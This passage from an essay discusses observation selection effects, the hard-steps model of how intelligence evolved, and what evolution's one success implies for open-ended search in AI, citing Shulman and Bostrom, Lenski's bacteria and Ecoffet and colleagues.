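Human-level intelligence may also have evolved on Earth only through extreme luck. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that it evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it evolves on one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, so we don't seem able to tell from our existence which possibility is true. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

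The strength of the effect depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, they should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers who actually exist, or of some relevant group of them. Our existence then fits both possibilities equally well. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, existing at all is also evidence that there are many observers. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, this makes the first possibility 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the second. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from so little evidence.

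Even under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the effect hides only the difficulty of whatever was needed to produce observers. Suppose echolocation evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us, and we consider the two equally likely. We would be here in either case, so discovering that bats echolocate makes the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis.

This matters for the dispute about novelty because much of what evolution produced, such as orchids and octopuses, wasn't needed to produce humans. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. But that ancestor already had a simple nervous system, and its own ancestors had already evolved complex cells, so the luck might have been in those shared steps.

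The timing of human evolution provides some evidence about how many improbable steps there were. A hard step is one that would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence needs *n* of them, then among the planets where it evolves at all:

share that succeed by time *t* = (*t* / *T*)^*n*

Here *T* is the total habitable time. Shulman and Bostrom cite a calculation that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion habitable years left, only 21% of planets that produce intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) finds that land plants might survive for up to 1.86 billion more years. With 1.86 billion years left, the share falls to about 9%, which makes seven hard steps less plausible. But a single step could still be improbable enough to make Earth a fluke.

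There may have been no hard steps. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* proposes that humans appeared late because Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable for complex life, but it doesn't claim to have refuted the older model. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a response on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that roughly three to nine hard steps would explain several features of life's history reasonably well.

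Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but does not destroy it. For an engineer, though, a process that usually works is very different from one that worked once.

### What one counterexample can refute

The best argument for applying evolution's example to AI needs only one success. A single exception refutes the claim that a fixed criterion always limits novelty, even if that exception was lucky or took billions of years and a vast number of organisms.

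Life on Earth refutes the claim that any search with a fixed rule for keeping variants will soon run out of new kinds of things. A critic who has found a fixed criterion in a program therefore still has to explain how that criterion would stop the search. Life on Earth doesn't refute every version of the claim, because its criterion is a condition rather than a score with a constant ranking, and its record is finite.

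Lenski's bacteria are a smaller counterexample, but observer selection doesn't affect it, because humans would be here whether or not the bacteria had evolved to eat citrate. The bacteria also show that a designer can learn little from one success, since the other populations lived under the same conditions and never evolved the ability.

A designer needs to know how often a given kind of search succeeds, but nobody can rerun the history of life to find out. Computer searches are easier to repeat. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a fixed time, splitting it into copies that continue with different random numbers, and measuring how far the copies diverge.
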